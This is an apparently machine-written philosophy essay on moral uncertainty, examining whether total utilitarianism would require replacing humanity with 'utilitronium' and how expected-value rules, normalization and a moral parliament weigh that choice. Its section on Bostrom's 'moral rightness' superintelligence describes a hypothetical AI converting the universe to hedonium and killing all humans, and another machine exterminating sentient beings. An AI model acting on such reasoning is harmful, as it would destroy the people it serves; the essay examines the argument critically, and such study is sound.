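# Moral Uncertainty and Option Value as Reasons to Preserve Humanity Before Maximizing Welfare

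## Why maximizing welfare could require replacing humans

Moral uncertainty means not knowing which moral theory is true. It differs from uncertainty about facts because two people can agree on everything an act will bring about and still not know whether the act is right. Philosophers who write about the far future have used moral uncertainty to address an awkward implication of total utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the largest sum of welfare, whoever has it. If people could one day rearrange matter on a large scale, the largest sum might come from arrangements with no humans in them, and total utilitarianism would then require the end of humanity. Several philosophers reply that nobody can be sure enough of the theory to act on it in this way. They argue that humans should stay alive, either as a hedge between moral theories or because someone has to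 be around to find out which theory is true. Economists use the term "option value" for the value of keeping a later, better-informed choice open.

Welfare here means how well a life goes for the one who lives it. Some utilitarians identify it with pleasure minus suffering, others with the satisfaction of preferences. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, gives the total utilitarian ranking exactly. Add up the lifetime welfare of every individual who ever exists in outcome x, do the same for outcome y, and x is at least as good as y if and only if

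u₁(x) + u₂(x) + … ≥ u₁(y) + u₂(y) + …

where each u is one individual's welfare. Extra lives worth living always improve an outcome on this ranking, and by the same amount however many there are already. For that reason writers on human extinction often cite total utilitarianism as the theory that makes extinction so bad: most of the loss would lie in the enormous number of good lives that nobody would get to live. The replacement argument starts from the same sum.

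### The argument, premise by premise

In 1984 the philosopher Dale Jamieson noted that many of his colleagues rejected total utilitarianism partly because a utilitarian apparently could not object to painlessly killing everyone and replacing them with equally happy new people. Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, quotes Jamieson and describes a case called Suboptimal Earth, in which someone can kill all humans, or all sentient beings on Earth, and replace them with genetically modified organisms, brains in vats or sentient machines. Total future welfare would be greater, possibly only slightly, so traditional utilitarianism implies that the killing would be right.

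The version that involves rearranging matter rests on four premises, and people get off at different ones.

On an additive view, the value of an outcome is the total welfare in it, so enough happy newcomers could make up for the deaths of existing people. One way to resist this conclusion is to hold that adding happy beings does not make the world better. Mogensen discusses this view as the principle of neutrality, and an argument he takes from John Broome suggests that it protects existing people less than one would expect. Suppose Afryea lives alone, at welfare level 5. By neutrality, adding Beom-seok at level 1 does not make things worse. Moving both of them to level 4 is then an improvement, since the same two people have more welfare in total and share it equally. So the world with both at 4 cannot be worse than the world with only Afryea at 5, even though she has lost a unit of welfare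 and only a supposedly neutral addition offsets her loss. With enough newcomers, the same reasoning applies to much larger losses. Someone who accepts neutrality can therefore deny that replacement is an improvement, but will have trouble showing, on grounds of welfare alone, that it is worse.

A unit of welfare counts the same in a human, a crow or a machine that feels, and the same in a person alive today as in one who does not exist yet. Baum and Owe (2022), in *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, a paper from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, call the arguments against speciesism, or favouring a species merely because it is that species, "absolutely compelling". But one can agree with them about species and still object to treating individuals as interchangeable, so that a gain to one can make up for the death of another. People make the same objection to a doctor killing one patient to give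 her organs to five others, and it counts against the rule that right acts maximize total welfare at least as much as against impartiality. The two are separable. Mogensen's definition only ranks outcomes, while Knutsson's adds the rule that the right acts are exactly those whose total well-being no available alternative would exceed. A person could accept the ranking, concede that a world without humans would be better, and still deny that anyone may bring it about.

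Other arrangements of matter produce more welfare per unit of resource. Baum and Owe point out that if evolution optimized humans for anything, it was reproduction. It would be a strange coincidence if the human body were also the best possible way to produce welfare. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, describe biological minds as a small corner of a much larger space of possible minds.

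Utilitronium is matter arranged to produce as much welfare as possible per unit of resource. If welfare is pleasure, it is called hedonium, a term Carl Shulman introduced in a 2012 essay, according to the EA Forum's *Hedonium* entry. Bostrom (2014), in *Science AMA series*, a question-and-answer session with readers, explained how an artificial intelligence with hedonism as its final goal might make it. The system would first build computronium, matter arranged for computing, and run digital minds on it in states of euphoria. It would then reduce the resources used per mind. It might simulate only the reward circuitry and leave out memory, perception, executive function and language. It might also model the mind coarsely, without the lower-level activity of neurons, look up the results of common computations in a table rather than repeat them, or have many minds share most of their hardware.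 Each of these changes would produce more pleasure from the same resources, provided that none of them destroys the pleasure.

Much of the disagreement is about that proviso. A reward circuit without memory or thought may have very little welfare, or none, depending on what welfare is. The Alignment Forum's *Utilitronium* entry describes utilitronium as relatively homogeneous matter, but adds that for more complex values no homogeneous arrangement would be best. Mogensen sets out a version of total utilitarianism that represents each life by a pair of numbers (a, b), where a measures something like John Stuart Mill's "higher pleasures" and b measures the lower ones. Any advantage in a outranks any advantage in b, so a single population at (100, 0) beats any number of lives at (0, b), however large b is. On this version, a universe full of bare pleasure would be worth less than a modest number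 of rich human lives. But the same reasoning would still favor replacing humans with minds that produced more of the higher goods per unit of resource.

This argument applies only if replacing humans is feasible. Nobody can do this today, so the conclusion is about what total utilitarianism would require of someone who could. Baum and Owe imagine a genie that grants a single wish and can do anything the laws of physics allow, but cannot do its own moral reasoning. They also take seriously that the attempt might fail, for example if people instructed an AI to maximize happiness and got a cosmos full of smiley faces with no value in it.

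Utilitarians have long responded to smaller cases, such as the doctor's, by saying that killing is unlikely to be the best act in real life. Knutsson considers how far this response works for killing everyone. In a forum thread, *how do most utilitarians feel about replacement thought*, participants raised a similar worry about overconfidence. The reply was to imagine an agent powerful enough to dominate everyone else on Earth, for whom the practical obstacles mostly disappear but the theoretical question remains.

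If all four premises hold, maximizing welfare requires replacing humans. Suppose a unit of resources yields h units of welfare when it supports humans and u units as utilitronium. If u is greater than h, each unit used to support humans yields u − h less welfare than it could, so total welfare is highest when humans get nothing. This is true even if the difference is small and humans use very few resources. Pearce (2019), in *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss*, draws the conclusion in general terms, writing that the classical utilitarian seems committed to converting all accessible matter and energy into utilitronium, including human and nonhuman animals.

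### A superintelligence that does what is right

The best-known version of the argument comes from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage that *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (Häggström, 2014) quotes and discusses. Bostrom considers which goals people should give a machine far more intelligent than they are. One proposal, which he calls moral rightness, is to let the machine work out what is objectively right, which humans have so far failed to do, and then act on it.

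Suppose hedonistic utilitarianism is correct, so that an act is right only if no feasible alternative would produce a greater balance of pleasure over suffering. The machine might then convert the accessible universe into hedonium, by building computronium and using it to run computations that amount to pleasurable experiences. Simulating existing human brains is not the most efficient way to produce pleasure, so Bostrom writes that "a likely consequence is that we all die."

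Unlike the machine in the smiley-face story, which misunderstands its instructions, this one carries them out correctly and gives its builders the morally right outcome they asked for. Better engineering would not help anyone who recoils from that outcome. They would have to reject the moral theory or find a reason not to act on it even if it may well be true. Bostrom was inclined to set the Milky Way aside for humans and convert the rest.

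Baum and Owe state the problem without assuming utilitarianism or any other particular theory. They call it the Difficult Question: given an opportunity to replace humans with something superior "in all morally relevant respects", where all humans would die as a result, should one take it? This wording rules out the objection that the successors would lack art, love, or dignity, because if those things matter morally, the successors have more of them. The remaining conflict is between intuitions. It seems good to make something better when we can, and being human does not seem to confer moral value by itself. Yet the loss of humanity also seems a catastrophe, and it seems far too much to ask people to bring about the deaths of everyone they care about. Baum and Owe call the two answers preservation and replacement, and they propose dividing the cosmos between them.

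### What "preserving humanity" can mean

Preserving humanity may mean preserving the people now alive, whom conversion into utilitronium would kill. Pearce suggests that almost everyone is unmoved by the idea of utilitronium partly because they expect not to survive the conversion, so the bliss made from their matter would not be theirs. But this meaning covers only present people. If everyone lived a full life and nobody had children, humanity would end without anyone being killed.

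Preserving humanity may also mean preserving the species, but the boundaries of humanity are unclear. Mogensen imagines a future with no human organisms but many billions of minds running on computers, descended from scans of human brains, with psychologies and virtual bodies much like ours. *Homo sapiens* would be extinct, but many people would hesitate to call this the extinction of humanity. He suggests that those who value humanity as a good thing that already exists will care how closely later beings resemble present people in mind and body.

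Finally, preserving humanity may mean preserving a civilization that can reflect on morality. Mogensen describes people concerned with the quality of the values that govern the future. Our present values are no doubt badly mistaken in places, but improving on them may offer the best chance of a good outcome. On this view, it would not matter if our descendants became very unlike us "provided that they become alien for the right reasons", that is, through changes in values that people could endorse along the way.

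In the near term, living people, the human species and a reflective civilization would nearly always survive or perish together, but over longer periods their fates could differ. A gradual handover to artificial minds, which the utilitarian philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö has welcomed, could let every living person die of old age and keep moral inquiry going while the species disappeared. Replacing humanity with Bostrom's economized hedonium would end all three, since a mind without memory, language or executive function cannot deliberate. An argument for keeping a reflective civilization is therefore not enough to show that any particular people, or the species, should be kept alive.

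Extinction can also happen with or without a successor. An engineered pandemic might kill every human and leave none. Total utilitarianism counts that as an enormous loss if the human future would have been good on balance. Extinction by replacement kills just as many people but leaves more welfare than before, so the same theory ranks it above survival. Total utilitarianism would favour leaving nothing only if the future held more suffering than happiness. Häggström describes the extreme case, in which every sentient being has negative welfare on balance. A machine following hedonistic utilitarianism would then try to exterminate them all, because the highest possible total would be zero.

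Definitions of catastrophe can hide this difference. Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that could bring intelligent life from Earth to an early end, or could drastically and permanently destroy its potential to develop in desirable ways. A total utilitarian might see a universe of utilitronium as fulfilling that potential.

### The conversion case

Suppose, for example, that humanity can convert every accessible galaxy into utilitronium, and that everyone agrees on this but is unsure which of two moral theories is true. They assign a credence (subjective probability) of p to total utilitarianism and 1 − p to a survival theory, which holds that ending humanity is gravely wrong and that a good human future needs only a modest share of resources.

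There are four options. Under CONVERT, everything becomes utilitronium and all humans die. Under NEVER, humans survive and permanently give up conversion. SPLIT converts everything except a preserve for humans, here one galaxy. WAIT leaves the cosmos as it is and postpones the choice.

The numbers in this calculation are invented. There are 10¹¹ galaxies, and converting each one yields the welfare of 10⁴⁵ good lives, so converting them all yields the welfare of 10⁵⁶ good lives. On the survival theory, ending humanity is as bad as losing 10¹³ lives.

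| Option | Value if total utilitarianism is true | Value if the survival theory is true |
|---|---|---|
| CONVERT | 10⁵⁶ | −10¹³ |
| NEVER | about 0 | 0 |
| SPLIT | 10⁵⁶ − 10⁴⁵ | 0 |
| WAIT | depends on the later choice | depends on the later choice |

The value of NEVER under total utilitarianism is rounded to zero. Humans who left the cosmos unconverted would also have welfare, perhaps a great deal of it. Häggström uses 10²⁴ beings as an illustrative population for a thriving Milky Way, which is one part in 10³² of the 10⁵⁶ figure.

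Published estimates offer a rough check on the size of the inputs. Baum and Owe cite 10¹¹ to 10¹² galaxies in the whole universe, only some of which may be reachable, and Bostrom mentions a hundred billion left for hedonium after the Milky Way is set aside. Häggström's illustrative figure for the number of beings one converted galaxy could hold is also 10⁴⁵. The reading notes in *Superintelligence 8* report Bostrom's estimate that the accessible universe could support at least 10⁸⁵ computational operations, or about 10⁵⁸ emulated human lives, which is a hundred times the total used here.

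The figure of 10¹³ has no such support. It amounts to more than a thousand lives for each person now living, which seems a fair way to express "gravely wrong", but someone who believed the survival theory might name a far larger number or refuse to name one. Many people who think it wrong to end humanity do not base that view on a count of lives. Stating the wrong in lives puts both theories on a single scale, which is as much an assumption of the case as the number is.

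## Weighing moral theories by expected value

The simplest way to combine the two columns of that table is the one people use for ordinary risks. Someone who insures a house does not expect it to burn down, but the loss would be so much larger than the premium that a small chance of fire is reason enough to pay. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, recommend treating moral theories the same way. They call the strength of the reasons for choosing an option its choiceworthiness. To find the expected choiceworthiness of an option A, multiply its choiceworthiness on each theory by the credence in that theory, and add:

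EC(A) = p₁ × CW₁(A) + p₂ × CW₂(A) + …

Here p₁ is the credence in theory 1 and CW₁(A) is the choiceworthiness of A if theory 1 is true. Their rule is to choose the option with the highest sum, if the sum can be calculated.

MacAskill and his coauthors use an example to argue that moral and factual uncertainty should be treated alike. Sophie is deciding whether to eat chicken. She is certain that it would be wrong to eat a person, in the moral sense of the word, but unsure whether chickens are persons. She also cannot tell whether her doubt is factual, about what chickens can experience, or moral, about which capacities make something a person. If the two kinds of doubt called for different treatment, she might have to put a lot of effort into finding out which kind she had before deciding what to eat, a result they find bizarre.

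We can assign probabilities to moral theories even if moral truths could not have been otherwise. The thousandth digit of π is also fixed, but someone who has not worked it out can sensibly pay up to ten cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the digit is a seven.

### Putting two theories on one scale

The sum means nothing unless the theories share a unit. Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty about Population Axiology*, show the difficulty with two populations. (An axiology is a ranking of outcomes as better or worse, without any rule about what people may do.) Population A has 4 people with an average welfare of 50, a total of 200. Population B has 16 people with an average of 25, a total of 400. B is better on the total view, which is the ranking behind total utilitarianism, and A is better on the average view, which ranks populations by average welfare. With a credence of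 one half in each view, the expected advantage of B over A seems to be

½ × (25 − 50) + ½ × (400 − 200) = 87.5.

So B wins. But the average view by itself determines only how the populations rank and the relative sizes of the gaps between them. Assigning 50 million to A and 25 million to B would represent the same view equally well, but the calculation would then come to about minus 12.5 million, and A would win.

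An intertheoretic comparison describes how much is at stake on one moral theory relative to another. Some philosophers think such comparisons are impossible, but others have proposed several ways to make them.

A content-based comparison starts from something the theories agree about. The total view and presentism, the view that only people who already exist count, both seem to attach the same value to improving a living person's health. They differ over whether future people's welfare counts too. Setting the two theories equal for living people therefore fixes the rest of the scale. This works less well for utilitarianism and prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for the worse off. Suppose a prioritarian values a life at the square root of its length in years, and a drug gives someone nine more years. For a sixteen-year-old, the prioritarian gain is √25 − √16 = 1 and the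 utilitarian gain is 9, so one prioritarian unit equals nine utilitarian ones. For a sixty-four-year-old, the prioritarian gain is only about 0.54, so one unit equals about seventeen. The theories agree that helping two people of the same age is twice as good as helping one, but setting their values equal for such cases gives a different exchange rate for each age.

A structural comparison uses only the pattern of the numbers each theory assigns to the options, not what the options are. Range normalization, proposed by the philosopher Ted Lockhart, makes the gap between the best and worst options equal on every theory. Variance normalization equalizes the spread, measured by the average squared distance from the mean. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord prefer variance normalization for theories that have no common unit, because they think it gives each theory equal influence. In their example, someone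 has 99% credence in a utilitarianism whose worst possible outcome is ten billion lives of agony, and 1% in an absolutist theory on which every option is either fine or forbidden. Range normalization makes one lie on the absolutist theory as bad as those ten billion lives on the utilitarian one. The absolutist theory then determines nearly every choice, even whether to lie to a murderer at the door. Variance normalization scales the absolutist theory down, because a theory with all its options at the extremes has a large spread.

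The same authors deny that the structure of moral theories reveals how they really compare. Suppose a utilitarian who counted only humans comes to count animals as well. We would naturally say that she values humans as much as before and now sees more at stake. In their example, a world has 100 humans and 800 animals, and each animal is worth half a human, so the humans are worth 100 in total and the animals 400. Equalizing the two theories' ranges of value cuts the value of the 100 humans to 20, as though starting to care about animals had made her care less about humans.

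### Why large populations dominate

Greaves and Ord ask what expected value implies for someone unsure about population axiology. They compare only how good outcomes are. They exclude theories that leave some outcomes unranked, rank them in a cycle, give no measure of how much better one outcome is than another, or make an outcome's value depend on whether it is the one that actually occurs. They acknowledge that this is a serious restriction, but within it they consider every view they know of that anyone advocates.

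| View | Value of a population | Value of adding one person when the population is already huge |
|---|---|---|
| Total | everyone's welfare added up | the new person's welfare |
| Average | average welfare | close to 0 |
| Variable value | average welfare, scaled by a function of population size that levels off | close to 0 |
| Presentism | welfare of those who already exist | 0 |
| Necessitarianism | welfare of those who will exist whatever one chooses | 0 |
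| Critical level | everyone's welfare added up, minus a fixed amount α per person | the new person's welfare minus α |

In their first scenario, someone can add one person whose life is worth living but whose welfare is below the average. Suppose average welfare is 50 and the new person's is 10. In a population of 99, the average falls by 0.4; in a population of 999,999, it falls by 0.00004. Total welfare rises by 10 in both cases. Given any nonzero credence in the total view, adding the person has the higher expected value once the population is large enough. This reverses a common intuition that such additions are good when there are few people and bad when there are many.

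In another scenario, an act would make present people slightly better off but create a small chance that no later generation will exist. On presentism, the gain is at most what present people receive, while on the total view, the expected loss grows without limit as the possible future population grows. Similarly, settling other planets would place a limited burden on present people, but the number of settlers could grow indefinitely.

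Greaves and Ord say that in such cases the total view overpowers its rivals. A larger population always helps the option that the total view favors, so once that option is ahead it stays ahead. Changing the exchange rate between the theories affects only how large the population must be for this to happen, as long as the rate does not vary with population size. A rival theory could prevent this only if its case against that option also grew without limit. Their example of such a theory is a "Reverse Total View", on which the value of an outcome is minus its total welfare, and they regard it as completely implausible.

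Critical-level views complicate the result. On these views, an extra life improves the world only if its welfare exceeds some level α, and the total view is the special case where α is zero. Credence split among several such views acts like credence in a single view whose critical level is their credence-weighted average. Someone with 40% credence in the total view and 10% in a view with critical level α should calculate as if she had 50% credence in a view with critical level α/5. This changes little if the extra lives are good. If they are barely worth living, the combined view may count each one as a loss, and enough of these losses would outweigh the value other theories place on expansion. Expected value could therefore count against filling the cosmos with barely happy minds. Utilitronium might avoid this problem if the same matter were used to make fewer, happier minds.

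Greaves and Ord also estimate whether overpowering would happen in practice, using the content-based scale. They consider someone unsure between the total view and a person-affecting view, which counts only present people or those who will exist in any case. Suppose humanity can expect another million years with seven billion new people per century, or 7 × 10¹³ people in total, and the present generation can cut the risk of imminent extinction by one in 100,000 if each person gives up 0.1% of their lifetime welfare. The benefit is then worth 700 million lives and the cost 7 million. The net gain on the total view is 99 times the loss on the person-affecting view, so the sacrifice has positive expected value if one's credence in the total view is more than about 1% of one's credence in the person-affecting view.

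In their settlement example, 100,000 planets are each inhabited for 200,000 years by a tenth of Earth's population at half the quality of life. In exchange, present people lose 10% of their quality of life for a century. The welfare gained is a hundred million times the welfare lost. They find that overpowering is harder to produce on structural scales and depends on the details of the normalization.

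### CONVERT against NEVER

In the conversion case, the welfare at stake under total utilitarianism is already on a scale of lives. NEVER has an expected value of about zero, and CONVERT has

p × 10⁵⁶ − (1 − p) × 10¹³.

The expected value of ending humanity is positive whenever p, the credence in total utilitarianism, is greater than about 10⁻⁴³. Someone who maximizes expected value would therefore have to end humanity even if they were almost certain that doing so is gravely wrong. For NEVER to outweigh total utilitarianism when p is 1%, ending humanity would have to be as bad as losing about 10⁵⁴ lives, which is 10⁴¹ times the figure in the case.

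Range normalization gives a different threshold. It assigns 1 to each theory's better option and 0 to its worse one, so the expected value of CONVERT is p and that of NEVER is 1 − p. CONVERT has the higher expected value only if p exceeds one half. With only two options, variance normalization gives the same threshold, because the variance of two values depends only on the difference between them.

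Humans do much better on this scale, but only because it ignores the size of the stakes. Even if conversion produced just one more good life than survival, the threshold would still be one half. Normalizing over only the options at hand also means that adding or removing an option can change the scale. One could normalize over a wider set instead, but Greaves and Ord point out that it is hard to say what the full set of possible options is.

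People may also be unsure which scale is right. In *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill (2019) finds it plausible to some extent that the scale with the higher stakes would mostly determine the choice, though he worries that acting on a very small credence in such a scale may be fanatical. Suppose p is 1%, and conversion is worth 10⁵⁶ lives on one version of total utilitarianism and 10¹³ on another, with the smaller version's stakes equal to those of the survival theory. CONVERT still has the higher expected value if at least about one part in 10⁴¹ of the credence in total utilitarianism goes to the larger version.

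But one can instead hold total utilitarianism's stakes fixed at 10⁵⁶ and be unsure about those of the survival theory. Suppose half of one's credence in the survival theory goes to a version on which ending humanity is as bad as losing 10⁵⁶ lives. Expected value then clearly favors NEVER. The result therefore depends on which theory's stakes one allows to grow. MacAskill and his coauthors describe a similar choice about animals. Someone who thought a unit of human welfare worth 10,000 times a unit of animal welfare, and now thinks them equal, may have raised the value of animals or lowered the value of humans. Similarly, a convert to total utilitarianism might conclude that utilitronium is worth vastly more than humanity, or that humanity is worth vastly less than she used to think.

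### Why the argument against extinction also makes humans replaceable

Greaves and Ord's extinction scenario gives people who doubt the total view a strong reason to protect humanity. But their formulas do not depend on whether future beings are human, so the same calculation favors human extinction when utilitronium would replace humanity.

In their own settlement example, suppose present people lost all of their quality of life for that century, rather than a tenth. The loss would be ten times as large, but the total view's advantage would still be about ten million to one. On the content-based scale, presentism offsets the total view even less than the survival theory does, because it can count at most the lives of the eight billion or so people now alive, far fewer than 10¹³.

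Someone who prioritizes preventing extinction because of a modest credence in the total view therefore needs a further reason to reject conversion. A rule against killing might provide one, and Greaves and Ord explicitly allow for such constraints on the pursuit of better outcomes. But if that person is also unsure of the constraint and treats it as one more theory to weigh, it must be given enormous weight to count for more than 10⁵⁶ lives.

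### Fanaticism

A method is fanatical if a tiny credence in enormous stakes can determine what it recommends. Greaves and Ord discuss whether their result refutes the expected-value method by showing that it is fanatical. They agree that this kind of objection is sometimes sound, since a tiny credence that setting cats on fire is wonderfully good should not make anyone do it. They also describe Bostrom's case of Pascal's Mugging, in which an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use secret powers to give you any finite reward you like. However unlikely his story is, some reward is large enough that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value.

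Expected value works well for house insurance, so they think it needs only a limited repair for tiny probabilities of huge stakes. They argue that their three scenarios are closer to the insurance case. Every known population axiology has serious problems, so a credence below about 1% in the total and critical-level views would be hard to justify. The recommendations are also not repugnant, since most people already think extinction would be very bad.

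Greaves and Ord think it much more reasonable to object to another implication of the method. Derek Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion is that for any population of very happy people, there is a better, far larger one in which every life is barely worth living. Maximizing expected value leads to something close to this even for someone who has almost no credence in the total view. For any happy population, there is some vast population that the method ranks higher, even though all its members are barely above the averaged critical level.

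Conversion falls between these examples. A person may have far more than 1% credence in total utilitarianism, so the case need not involve a tiny probability, but killing everyone is at least as repugnant as anything in the examples. Discarding every credence below, say, one in a million would raise the threshold from 10⁻⁴³ to one in a million, but it would not help humans if the people deciding had 1% credence in total utilitarianism.

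Those who think no number of lives could justify ending humanity might try to represent the wrong as infinite. NEVER would then have the highest expected value given any nonzero credence in the survival theory. *Moral Uncertainty* gives a corresponding case in which Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie. He is 99% sure of utilitarianism and has 1% credence in a theory on which lying is absolutely wrong. If that wrong is infinite, maximizing expected value requires him to let the ten people die.

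The philosopher Jacob Ross suggested either accepting the result or having at most an infinitesimal credence in such theories. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord think the second response is overconfident, since Kant, on some readings, held such a theory. They also think there is a more serious problem than the unwelcome verdict, which is that expected values become undefined. Doug should have some credence in a theory on which failing to save the ten is infinitely wrong, so both of his options have some chance of being infinitely right and some chance of being infinitely wrong. The same would happen in the conversion case if anyone had even slight credence that failing to maximize welfare is infinitely wrong.

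Their main defense is that factual uncertainty raises the same problem. Churchgoing might lead to an infinitely good heaven, and no one has a fully satisfactory way to handle that possibility either. They expect whatever solves the factual problem to solve the moral one. This is a fair defense of treating the two kinds of uncertainty alike, but it leaves Doug without an answer. They also suggest that absolutist theories may only rank options, without measuring how much worse one is than another. Scoring each option by its rank on each theory would then remove the infinite stakes. A survival theory of that kind would still count, but it could no longer overrule every other theory.

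### Following one theory

My Favourite Theory is the rule that one should do whatever is permissible on the theory one thinks most likely. It needs no common scale, and a theory cannot dominate the decision just because its stakes are high. In the conversion case, under this rule as under range normalization, one should convert if p is above one half and not otherwise.

That agreement disappears once there are more than two theories. MacAskill and his coauthors imagine someone with 2% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in each of 98 slightly different versions of prioritarianism, which all recommend the same act. Utilitarianism is her favorite theory, so she must follow it even though she is 98% sure it is wrong. Likewise, someone with 2% credence in total utilitarianism and 98% spread over many survival theories, each with less than 2%, would have to choose CONVERT.

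The obvious remedy is to count similar theories as one. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defend My Favourite Theory, count two theories as the same only if one is certain never to face a choice on which they differ. This makes the rule precise, but it splits most people's credence into tiny fragments. Gustafsson later suggested grouping all theories that share a scale and maximizing expected choiceworthiness within the group that has the most credence. This leads back to 10⁻⁴³ if total utilitarianism and the survival theory share a scale, and leaves the original problem unsolved if they do not.

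One could instead choose the option most likely to be permissible, a rule called My Favourite Option. If 98% of one's credence is in survival theories, this rule selects NEVER. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord object that neither rule accounts for how much is at stake. It seems reckless to do something that is slightly better than the alternative according to a theory with 51% of one's credence, but gravely wrong according to a theory with the other 49%. In the conversion case, though, ignoring the stakes keeps humans alive. Bargaining between theories is one attempt to give each some influence without needing a common scale of value.

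### Whether moral doubt should guide action at all

Elizabeth Harman and Brian Weatherson reject all of these rules. On their view, what a person ought to do depends on which moral theory is true, whatever her credence in it, so moral doubt gives nobody a reason to keep humans alive. Conversion would be right if total utilitarianism is true and wrong if the survival theory is true, even for someone nearly certain of the opposite.

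Weatherson objects to philosophers who, like Pascal, expect others to act on their view as soon as they admit it might be true. Asking people to act on a view once its probability passes 10⁻⁴³ is a very clear example. Critics also call hedging fetishistic, because they think a good person cares about other people, not about doing whatever turns out to be right.

Greaves and Ord reply that telling someone to follow the true theory is "singularly unhelpful" if they do not know which theory is true. MacAskill and his coauthors answer with a case about a person's own good. Charlie is fairly confident that only pleasure makes a life go well, but he has some credence that friendship and achievement matter too. He can enter a machine that would give him a slightly more pleasant life in which his friendships and achievements would be illusions. Even if only pleasure matters, there seems to be a sense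 in which he should refuse, because he would be risking a great deal for a small gain.

"Should" here means what a rational and conscientious person would choose given her beliefs. One can accept this sense and still agree that the true theory determines what is really right. Charlie's case is a good reply to the claim that uncertainty never matters, but it does not show that expected choiceworthiness is the correct way to take uncertainty into account. Charlie's caution would be just as sensible under a method that did not let 10⁵⁶ possible lives outweigh every other consideration.

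## The moral parliament

A moral parliament is an imagined assembly in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to a person's credence in it, and the person should do whatever the assembly would decide. This applies the procedure of real legislatures to one person's doubts. Legislators who disagree about basic values can reach decisions without first working out what one party's concerns are worth in units of another's. Nick Bostrom suggested the idea in 2006, developed it with the philosopher Toby Ord, and described it briefly in a 2009 blog post. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) gave the first formal account.

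### How the delegates decide

Suppose someone is 10% confident in total utilitarianism and 90% confident in egoism, the view that people should do whatever is best for themselves. Her parliament of 100 delegates would have 10 utilitarians and 90 egoists. The delegates then bargain, and can trade votes on one issue for votes on another or propose compromises. After that they vote, and the option with the most votes wins.

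Under ordinary majority rule, the 90 egoists could ignore everyone else. Bostrom and Ord therefore have the delegates falsely believe that the vote sets up a lottery in which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Each vote then seems to change an option's chance by one percentage point, so even a large majority has a reason to bargain with a small minority. No lottery actually takes place, which spares the person from occasionally having to do something that almost no delegate supported.

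The credences of 10% and 90% come from Bostrom's post, reproduced in the LessWrong discussion thread *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*. He expected someone with these credences to live mostly selfishly, but perhaps to give some income to research on existential risk.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the parliament has to decide whether to make the donation and how to spend the weekends. The utilitarians assign 100 units to the donation and 10 to volunteering at weekends. The egoists assign 1 unit to keeping the money and 10 to leisure. Each utilitarian offers the egoists her vote on weekends for five of their votes on the donation. She expects to lose 0.1 units and gain 5, while the egoists expect to lose 0.05 and gain 0.1. Each side compares only its own gains and losses, so the two sides' units don't need to be comparable. Once all ten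 utilitarians have traded, the donation passes by 60 votes to 40 and the weekends go to leisure.

The result depends on the rate at which delegates trade votes. One participant in the thread argued that delegates who want good terms will claim to care as much as possible about everything, so every trade would be one vote for one vote. The utilitarians would then have only 20 votes for the donation and would lose. Another participant replied that the delegates are imaginary, so we can stipulate that they reveal their true preferences.

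### What the lottery achieves

Newberry and Ord call the lottery rule proportional chances voting. They also have the delegates act as if the rule applied, while the option with the most votes actually wins. In their example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has 40% credence in a utilitarianism that counts only humans, 30% in one that also counts vertebrates, 10% in one that counts all animals, and 20% in a rule against eating pork. She would enjoy the pie most. Under My Favourite Theory she would order the pie, and under My Favourite Option she would order the linguine, because she has 50% credence in theories that favour it. In the parliament, 60 of the 100 delegates strongly oppose the pie, 10 strongly oppose the clams, and nobody strongly opposes the curry. Newberry and Ord think the delegates would probably settle on the curry, though they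 admit the example is not detailed enough to prove it.

The parliament avoids several problems with other methods. Delegates need no common scale of value. A theory cannot gain seats by treating everything as having enormous stakes, so a theory with tiny credence cannot control the decision. It also makes no difference whether 90 utilitarian delegates represent one theory or ten variants of it, if they agree about the choice at hand.

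Newberry and Ord also argue that maximizing expected choiceworthiness tends to favor extreme options over compromises. Suppose theory 1 gives option A a score of 100 and option B a score of 0, theory 2 does the opposite, and both give a compromise C a score of 52. If the two theories' scores are on the same scale, C has the highest expected value only when the credence in each theory is between 48% and 52%. At 60% credence in theory 1, A has an expected value of 60, compared with 52 for C.

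The parliament can choose C at the same credences. Without a deal, the lottery gives theory 1's delegates an expected score of 60 and theory 2's delegates 40. If the two groups agree to cast 20 votes for A and 80 for C, their expected scores rise to 61.6 and 41.6. C then wins because it has the most votes. Theory 1's delegates accepted the deal because they believed the lottery would decide the outcome, and they end up with 52, less than the 60 they expected without a deal.

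### Cycles

Voting systems can produce cyclic majorities, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Newberry and Ord regard this problem, known as the Condorcet paradox, as a major theoretical defect of the parliament. The conversion case can illustrate the paradox if we divide credence equally among total utilitarianism and two other theories with the following rankings.

| Theory | Best | Middle | Worst |
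|---|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism | CONVERT | WAIT | NEVER |
| A cautious theory that values survival | WAIT | NEVER | CONVERT |
| A theory that condemns indecision above all | NEVER | CONVERT | WAIT |

Two thirds of the delegates prefer CONVERT to WAIT, two thirds prefer WAIT to NEVER, and two thirds prefer NEVER to CONVERT. If the parliament first chooses between WAIT and NEVER and then compares the winner with CONVERT, CONVERT wins and humanity ends. If it first chooses between CONVERT and WAIT and then compares the winner with NEVER, NEVER wins and humanity survives.

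Considering more decisions together reduces the problem, because the delegates can then make deals across them. The problem disappears if a single session settles every choice a person will ever make, but nobody could work out what such a session would decide. Newberry and Ord recommend using common sense about when to convene the parliament. They also cite Nick Beckstead's result that any method for handling factual uncertainty must be reckless about tiny probabilities, too timid about large gains, or inconsistent across choices. They conclude that avoiding fanaticism almost requires accepting cycles.

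### CONVERT against NEVER

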